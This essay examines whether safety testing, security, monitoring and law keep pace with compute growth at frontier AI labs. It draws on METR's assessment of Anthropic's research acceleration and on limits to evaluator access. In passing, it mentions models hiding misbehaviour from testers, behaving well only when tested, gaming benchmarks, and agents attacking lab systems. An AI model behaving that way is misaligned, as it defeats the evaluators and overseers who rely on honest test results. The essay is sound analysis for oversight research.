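# Compute growth at frontier AI labs and whether safety, security and oversight keep up

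## What the concern is, and what "keeping up" means

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in existence. There are only a few. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. These companies are very quickly adding compute, which is computing power measured in operations, chip-hours or money. The concern is that the means of checking what they do with it are growing more slowly. Together, these means are called "institutional readiness", the ability of a lab, its outside checkers and governments to test, secure, monitor, understand and stop an AI system in time.

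The concern is about relative speed, so a lab can fall behind even if its safety work improves every year, and it can keep up while growing very fast if its checks grow as fast.

### What a frontier lab does with compute

Training compute creates a model by adjusting billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well. Inference compute runs the model afterwards, to answer a customer or to do a job for the lab's own staff. Popular accounts cover only these two uses and leave out much of the compute that labs use for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training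 material that models generate), basic research and other development work. Two smaller Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and final runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the operations performed than of the money spent.

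An outsider who watches only released models and their training runs therefore misses most of a lab's research. Inference is the other large use of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between R&D and serving around a billion users.

That distinction is less clear for agents, which are AI models that take actions with software tools over many steps, alone or alongside other agents. Running an agent is inference, but if the agent is writing code for the lab's next model, it is also capability research, meaning work to make models more able. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) identifies a possible role for AI at each stage of the research process: proposing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Much of this is internal use, in which a lab runs its own models for research, testing and engineering,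 often before any public release.

### Adding compute to a problem

A lab can use more compute on a single question in several ways. It can let the model produce more intermediate reasoning before it answers. It can run the model many times and keep an attempt that passes some check. Or it can have many agents work on the question at once and share what they find.

OpenAI used the last of these on a large scale in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth. Business Today's *OpenAI says it cracked 90-year-old Navier-Stokes maths problem in 88 hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI began training a new internal model in late August and put it to work on the problem on September 1, after hearing rumours that others had solved two famous open problems. Around 10,000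 agents worked in groups, some looking for a proof and others for a counterexample. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers passed useful ideas between groups. After about 88 hours the agents had shown that solutions can break down, which settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that the model was not available to the public. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" on a call.

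Smaller sums can also achieve a lot. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of ten mathematical problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade, and that Anthropic spent $100,000 on finding weaknesses in cryptography. Willison adds that OpenAI did not reveal how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution, so the cost per success is unknown.

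Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours, which is less than four days, make at most 880,000 agent-hours. If a person spent one minute reviewing each agent-hour (an invented rate, for illustration), the review would take about 14,700 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work.

Compute can move this fast because a lab can reassign chips it already rents, and because each additional agent is a copy that nobody has to recruit or train. Only this redirection of existing capacity is quick, since building chips and data centres takes far longer than 88 hours. Safety, security and oversight have no similar shortcut. A lab that wants twice as many security reviewers has to find them, hire them and teach them its systems, which takes months. Someone has to design and try out any new testing procedure, and a legislature has to pass any new law.

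### Five claims, and a definition

"Safety isn't keeping up" is too vague to check. It bundles together at least five claims, and the evidence for each is different:

- Testing lags. New models arrive faster than labs and outside evaluators can find out what they are able to do. Relevant evidence includes how long testing takes, whether internal use starts before it ends, and whether the tests can still tell a dangerous model from a safe one.
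- Security lags. The defences around model weights, and around the computers that agents can reach, improve more slowly than the attackers do. Agents themselves may be among the attackers.
- Monitoring lags. Monitoring means recording and reviewing what models do so that someone can notice trouble and act. The claim is that a shrinking share of agents' work gets this treatment, or that it comes too late.
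- Public understanding lags. People outside the labs fall further behind on what the labs have built and how they use it.
- Law lags. Binding duties take effect after the practice they address has already changed.

A lab might pass on testing but fail on security, and a country might have good laws but a badly informed public. These problems also need different remedies, since hiring more reviewers doesn't help a legislature.

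Chan and colleagues define some of the terms used to discuss "keeping up". In their definition, a person has oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs, and oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, in expertise, staff time and tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. A company with plenty of capacity can still have a wide gap if it decides that reviewing costs too much. Because people disagree about how much oversight is enough, Chan and colleagues focus on changes in demand and leave its absolute level open.

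By this definition, readiness keeps up when the gap does not widen. A review team that grows more slowly than the lab's compute may still be keeping up, if the models have become less error-prone and need less checking. A lab can also keep up and still be unsafe, if the gap was too wide at the start.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The worry that technology changes faster than the rules for it is much older than frontier AI. Legal scholars call it the pacing problem, a phrase that appears in the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). (In current AI debates, "pacing" means something else, deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance.) The book's introduction uses privacy law as an example. Regulators write rules for information technology as it exists at the time, and the technology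 then changes until the wording no longer fits.

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011), a chapter of the same book, traces the problem to two causes. Many laws are written as if the world were static, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. The Delaney Clause is an example of the first cause. In 1958 the US Congress used it to ban any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists then thought carcinogens were rare, but researchers soon learned that about half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, courts refused to let them, and Congress did not fix the law until 1996. The outdated rule was too strict, so a lag in law does not always mean too little regulation. Marchant saw two solutions, slowing the technology or making law more adaptable, but thought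 history showed that technologies with economic or military value were highly unlikely to be slowed.

Faster lawmaking would not be enough, for a reason David Collingridge gave in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can still control a technology but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of his work, much of which is about ways around it. Collingridge wanted societies to favour decisions they could later correct, which meant keeping several technical options open, choosing systems that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that depend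 on specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI relies on huge data centres, so it looks badly placed on the last point.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on several decades of environmental and safety regulation, finds that the dilemma is real but that societies have often managed it. Regulation of car exhaust, for example, came after millions of dirty cars were on the road, and then largely caught up. Catching up is easiest where people already understand how the harm occurs, as with known pollutants. It has also worked for civil aviation and nuclear power, where engineers can build in several layers of protection and a fairly small number of competent organisations run the risky equipment. It is harder when the causes of harm are newly discovered, when risks depend on how people respond to a technology, or when capabilities are diffuse and loosely defined.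 The article counts lagging and then catching up as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

Frontier AI has features from both lists. General-purpose models are a very loosely defined capability, and some of the feared failures, such as a model hiding its misbehaviour from testers, have no long record for regulators to study. But a handful of labs do most of the frontier work, so a regulator has few organisations to monitor. I would not infer from the history of cars and reactors either that law will catch up with frontier AI or that it can't.

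In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, restated both ideas for AI policy in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma to explain Anthropic's earlier caution. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. So it supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It hoped lawmakers could later use the disclosures to decide what to target. Anthropic had met the same difficulty in its own voluntary safety policy, where fixed lists of requirements tended to take up effort on things that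 turned out to matter little and to miss some of the biggest risks.

Amodei now considers that stage over, largely because of what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model revealed about AI and cybersecurity. In the essay, he proposes that models above a compute threshold undergo mandatory outside testing covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that the government be able to block any model that fails. He also worries that governments' early actions are "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. He gives no calculation for the one-year figure and runs a company that any such law would regulate, so the figure is best read as an informed impression.

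### A simple formula for lag

For monitoring, at least, it is possible to be more exact. Suppose that people and tools review a share c0 of what a lab's agents do. If the agents' activity grows by a factor a each year, and review capacity grows by a factor b, then after t years:

share reviewed = c0 × (b/a)^t

The formula follows from dividing the amount reviewed, which grows as b^t, by the total, which grows as a^t. The numbers below are invented and start from 100 units of activity, with 60% reviewed, a = 3 and b = 1.5.

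| Year | Activity | Reviewed | Not reviewed | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 300 | 90 | 210 | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 135 | 765 | 15% |

In this example, reviewers more than double their output in two years, but the unreviewed amount still grows about nineteenfold. How the share changes depends only on the ratio of b to a. With b = 2.5, the share would fall much more slowly, to 50% after one year and about 42% after two. With b = 3, it would stay at 60%.

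A value of 3 for a is plausible. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's compute spending as growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But spending is a poor measure of what agents do. The same list shows capacity for running agents growing 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the value of a depends a lot on what one counts. Figures for b are harder to find. Chan and colleagues noted in March 2026 that there was little data even on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

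The formula also treats every unit of activity as equally worth reviewing, but a team that can pick out the riskiest 15% may be safer than one that reads a random 60%. The formula fits some of the five claims better than others. Law and public understanding don't consist of activity to be reviewed, so the natural measure of their lag is time, such as the months between a lab's first use of a model and the public learning that it exists.

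The main assumption is that review does not scale with compute. If people do the reviewing, b is roughly how fast the staff and their skill grow. If AI systems do the reviewing, a lab can add reviewers as quickly as it adds agents, and b could match a. Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect this to some extent. Agents leave extensive logs of their work, constant monitoring is acceptable for software but not for employees, and automation may free researchers' time for oversight. But they also say that AI-made errors may be harder to spot, and that researchers who no longer do the hands-on work may lose the knowledge they need to catch mistakes.

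Mathematics offers a clear example in which checking scaled with compute but human understanding did not. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every logical step. The proof passed several independent checks. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers exceeded 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes a description of it as an "unreadable travesty of slop".

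Most of what a lab needs to review is harder to check than a proof. A program can confirm that code runs, but there is no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for deciding whether an agent had a good reason to open a file, or whether a model behaved well only because it was being tested. An AI reviewer can give an opinion on such questions, but someone then has to work out how far to trust the reviewer.

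Automated review also uses chips that the lab could put to other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models safety work as competing for compute with capability research and serving customers. On this view, b depends partly on budget decisions. The paper also considers safety workloads that advance capability as a side effect, in which case using more compute for review could raise a as well as b.

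## Measuring how fast a lab is scaling

Outsiders have six main measures they could use for the growth factor a in the lag formula: chips and power, money, compute per training run, the division of compute among uses, the time between releases, and the rate of capability gain. The first few are easier to count, but the last matters most for readiness because testers and security teams have to deal with what a model can do, regardless of what the lab spent on it.

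### What a lab buys and how it uses it

Labs rarely say how many chips they have, so analysts such as Epoch AI estimate the number from chip makers' sales, announced contracts and images of data centres under construction. Electricity supply gives a rough check. An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws about 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 with its share of the servers and cooling, so one gigawatt can run around 700,000 of them. Power figures tend to understate growth in compute, because newer chips perform more operations per watt. Data centres can take years to build, so estimates based on announcements tend to be too high. Several labs also rent from the same cloud companies, which makes it hard to tell which lab is using which chips.

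Financial figures come from company filings, leaks and press estimates. The largest in circulation is an estimate by The Information, cited in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. This is an upper estimate of Anthropic's commitments, many of which stretch years ahead. Spread evenly over five years, a period chosen only for illustration, it would come to about $103 billion a year, and over ten years to half that. Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year is more useful for judging pace. But spending grows faster than compute when chips are scarce, and more slowly when the price per operation falls.

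Most frontier labs no longer publish the compute behind a training run. OpenAI withheld it for GPT-4 in 2023, for example. If outsiders know the model's size, they estimate the compute by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six, which is roughly how many operations each weight needs per token. Otherwise they multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the lab achieves in practice, and the length of the run. With invented numbers, 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, at 40% efficiency for 90 days, give about 3 × 10^26 operations. An error in any input causes a proportional error in the estimate. Final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, so a lab can speed up its research greatly without changing the estimate for its final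 run.

How a lab divides its compute among uses would be more informative, but almost nobody outside the lab can see it. The figures from Z.ai and MiniMax are rare exceptions. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Audited disclosures could fill this gap, though safety and capabilities work are hard to separate. A tool that helps agents find bugs, for example, serves both equally well.

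Anyone can count the days between public releases, but that count can miss important models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and 61 days later announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more important model that it did not release to the public. Companies also choose when to launch a model and what to call a new version, and they may launch a small, cheap model that is not an advance. A better date, which only the lab can supply, is the day most of its employees can start using a model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR used this date in its study of Anthropic because it puts released and unreleased models on one timeline.

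### The rate of capability gain

One of the two main ways to measure the rate of capability gain is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR originally found that it doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's 2026 update, puts the newer rate at about tenfold a year. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of roughly four months, or eightfold a year. Its examples are four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. The time horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so the trend depends a lot on which models are compared.

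This measure is close to its upper limit. METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what its tasks can measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's update on public models, concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. When models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores can't rise much further, so progress can look slower than it is.

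The second is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI built to combine many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the tests are at the same time. In its usual form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because every model and benchmark is on one scale, analysts can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks link the internal scores to the public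 ones, so the two indexes are not directly comparable. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later line's slope by the earlier line's.

Epoch AI found strong evidence in three of four measures that progress had sped up since 2023. The best fit used one trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another for all other models. In that fit, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI did not settle on a precise growth rate.

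### Anthropic's figures on AI building AI

*When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic makes its models rather than the models themselves, which the earlier measures cover. It is the most detailed account a lab has published of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors. Anthropic reserves the term for the end point, a system that designs its successor without human help, and says it has not reached that point. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

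The essay also cites experiments. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful approach, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had a second copy of Claude judge whether Claude's or the researcher's next step was better. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time, against 51% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human chose badly, so the result shows improvement between models but does not show that Claude has better judgement than the staff.

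Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware points out that the figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. The planned share sale gives Anthropic an obvious reason to present its progress as fast.

The figure that drew the most criticism came from a poll. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company thought the true figure somewhat lower but found the claim plausible. A fourfold figure had already appeared in the model's system card, the document a lab publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complains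 that nobody outside could tell what it meant. Redwood, a nonprofit AI safety group, lists several things that "4x" might mean:

- AI is as useful as making every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is worth less again if some of that work was only worth doing because AI made it cheap.

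Redwood's own guess for the first of these was about 1.55x, with low confidence. It also set out how faster staff turn into faster progress:

research speed = (staff speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

overall pace = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

In Redwood's model, labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, and roughly a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. With experiment compute held fixed, staff working four times faster raise the overall pace of progress to about 1.75 times its original rate, and staff working 1.55 times faster raise it to only about 1.2 times. To double the pace, staff would have to work about 5.3 times faster. Anthropic's system card had said that doubling would need a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40x, which Redwood found very hard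 to believe. Redwood admits that its exponents are uncertain and that other plausible values would change the results substantially.

METR had raised similar problems with an earlier Anthropic staff survey. In its review of the company's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In METR's own survey, participants reported a median 3-fold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, and METR (2026) suspects they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

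### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR published better evidence on November 5, 2026, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a passage from the report that also lists Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and metrics on the main stages of training. METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

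Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and gradable results, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Nobody knows how far the gains carry over to more open-ended work.

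The main public evidence is the AECI, on which Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of them fitted the data about equally well. Using models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other labs. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

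Mowshowitz argues that, from public models alone, one could still read Mythos Preview as a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. But the later unreleased models stayed on the faster path, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but it called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would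 stop further acceleration over the next year.

Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubling is therefore the judgement of a competent outside team. A published benchmark analysis supports it but is also consistent with a much smaller number.

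The number matters because Anthropic's frontier safety policy, its published statement of which dangerous abilities it tests for and how it will respond, includes a threshold for the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in that report implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible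 that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In its S-1, the prospectus for its share listing, Anthropic says that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks the company has already met it.

### Whether compute is still the driver

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, it still adds the same amount of progress each year, so something else must explain the increase.

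Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", improvements in method that get more from each operation, so the growth rates of the two add up. If, as Redwood guesses, training compute supplies a third of normal progress and better methods two thirds, doubling the total rate requires methods to contribute five thirds, or 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of about two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so if labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that range, or about four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find as a lab uses up the easy ones, Cotra guesses that the current figure is around ten.

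In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12-fold. Cotra finds the match striking, but it is weak support because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and, under Redwood's formula, a true 12-fold speed-up would make the overall pace nearly three times as fast.

Cotra's calculation assumes that compute for experiments grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, the lab has a strong reason to give them K times as much compute, because otherwise their ideas would have to wait to be tested. In the formula Tadepalli borrows from Redwood's post, research speed then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, this split attributes 44%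 of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

The split depends on whether Anthropic expanded its research compute in step, which the dropped check of its compute allocation might have helped to show. Moving chips from customers to research loses the company revenue, so it may have added fewer than the formula suggests, and AI's share would then be higher. Still, Tadepalli identifies a real gap, because a finding about training compute does not cover compute for experiments.

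The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models didn't show a similar change until late 2025. Perhaps large-scale training in reasoning gave both labs the same boost, and Anthropic got it later. Coding agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's speed-up, so a lab can evidently double its pace without them. This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, but not its view that AI causes most of the acceleration now. METR's reasons for the second view are redacted.

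The claim that compute drives progress therefore still holds, but in a narrower form. A regulator who tracked only the size of training runs, as legal compute thresholds encourage, would have missed this acceleration, but might have caught part of it if they could also see the compute used for experiments.

### Doubling times and a fixed review period

A yearly growth factor g converts into a doubling time in months:

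doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

For Anthropic's compute spending, g is 4. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693 and that of 4 is 1.386, so the doubling time is six months. Now suppose that a safety review takes three months (an invented but realistic period). During the review, spending grows by a factor of 4^(3/12), or 1.41. By the time the reviewers finish, the lab is spending 41% more on compute than when they began. The same calculation for other growth factors gives:

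| What grows | Factor per year | Doubling time | Growth during a three-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute capacity | 2.6 | 8.7 months | 27% |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 | 7.6 months | 32% |
| Time horizon, older trend | 3.3 | 7.0 months | 35% |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 | 6.0 months | 41% |
| Capacity for running agents | 4.6 | 5.5 months | 46% |
| Time horizon, newer trend | 10 | 3.6 months | 78% |

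As long as g stays the same, the lab grows by the same percentage during every review of a fixed length, so reviews fall no further behind in proportion. They fall further behind when growth speeds up. Doubling the pace of exponential growth halves the doubling time and squares the yearly factor. Squaring 3.3 gives about 10.9, which is close to the newer trend in time horizons. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast, a three-month review spans what used to be six months of progress, and the company would have to finish in six weeks to be no further behind than before. With a speedup of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the review spans about four months of progress at the old pace, rising to nine months with a speedup of 3, the high end.

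Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every lab publish two numbers: how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. A lab could do this alone and without revealing how its models work. The date staff first get access to each model would supply much of the first number, and METR has shown that Anthropic records it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, so outsiders may be able to measure both numbers.

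## Checking whether safety testing keeps up with new models

Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to publish how long they take to check a system. That time includes choosing which dangerous abilities to look for, building tests for them, getting access to the model, running the tests, interpreting the results and then deciding whether to release the model. Faster progress affects each step differently, and a rushed step usually leaves signs that an outsider can look for.

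Much of the public evidence comes from one July 2026 news article, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Its claims deserve different amounts of trust, because some come from named evaluators, some from unnamed ones, and some have no stated source.

### Choosing abilities and building tests

Labs largely agree on what to test for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies. The most common concerns are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Fewer companies look for models that could copy themselves across servers or hide their aims from their developers.

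A list of risks written for last year's models can miss new ones in this year's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a literature survey led from Oxford University, lists the search for unprecedented risks as an unsolved problem, partly because databases of past incidents are unrepresentative. In a note added to its post in April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced "tracked capability levels", meant to flag less extreme risks sooner. A lab probably hasn't searched enough for new risks if it tests a much more capable model for exactly the same abilities as the last one and doesn't explain why.

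Evaluators need two kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model can do when pushed. Safety evaluations, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses the term, measure how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, for instance when someone asks about a drug dose. Anthropic admits that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that someone built.

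Tests become less useful as models improve. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the technology company Cisco, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking", and that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test. Karbasi is the only person the article names for this claim, but others have reported similar problems. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said it had received a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, and METR also lacked hard enough tests when it measured Mythos Preview's time horizon. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. The claim is therefore well supported, at least for cybersecurity and AI research.

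The evidence on cost is thinner. Axios reports that larger tests use so much compute that building them is becoming too expensive, but it names no source and gives no figure. Canal says that to build the harder benchmark responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each and which the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for. If the benchmark needed 40 of them, a hypothetical number, they would cost $2 million to $4 million, not including the cost of running models. One frontier lab dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could find new vulnerabilities on the open internet.

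If a lab reports scores close to the maximum and has no harder test to follow them, its tests have fallen behind its models.

### Getting access and running the tests

The best-known claim in the Axios article is that evaluators now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Axios attributes this to "some testers", without naming them or saying how many there were, and says it is true "in some cases". The article gives no source for its claim that evaluators often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, supports both claims on the record, but only in general terms. He blames the short windows and limited access on the arrangement being voluntary, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with the labs. The evidence is therefore one article and one named witness, and there is no public record of how long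 each evaluator had with each model.

Some evaluators' access has improved since July. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations.

A calculation shows why a cap matters. Suppose an evaluator has 200 tasks and wants ten attempts at each, because a model does not do the same thing every time. An agent calls the model 300 times per attempt, and the lab allows 100 calls a minute, or 144,000 a day. (All of these numbers are invented.)

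days needed = tasks × attempts × calls per attempt / calls allowed per day

The evaluation needs 200 × 10 × 300 = 600,000 calls. An evaluator with sole use of the connection finishes in 4.2 days. If four evaluators share it equally, each gets 36,000 calls a day and needs 16.7 days.

Now suppose the lab allows only five days, and the model has a dangerous ability that shows up in one in ten attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts at a task is 1 − 0.9^n.

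| Situation | Days for the full test | Attempts per task in five days | Chance of seeing the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole use | 4.2 | 10 | 65% |
| Shared by four | 16.7 | 3 | 27% |
| Shared by four, with three times as many calls per attempt | 50 | 1 | 10% |

An evaluator with a short window can still publish a result, but the result is less likely to include the dangerous behaviour, and readers can't tell this from the final score alone. The third row shows what happens as models manage longer tasks and evaluators need longer tests. The time horizon has been growing between three- and tenfold a year, and unless the access limit grows as fast as the number of calls, each evaluation takes longer than the last. These figures exclude the days evaluators spend setting up, fixing failed runs and reading what the agents did.

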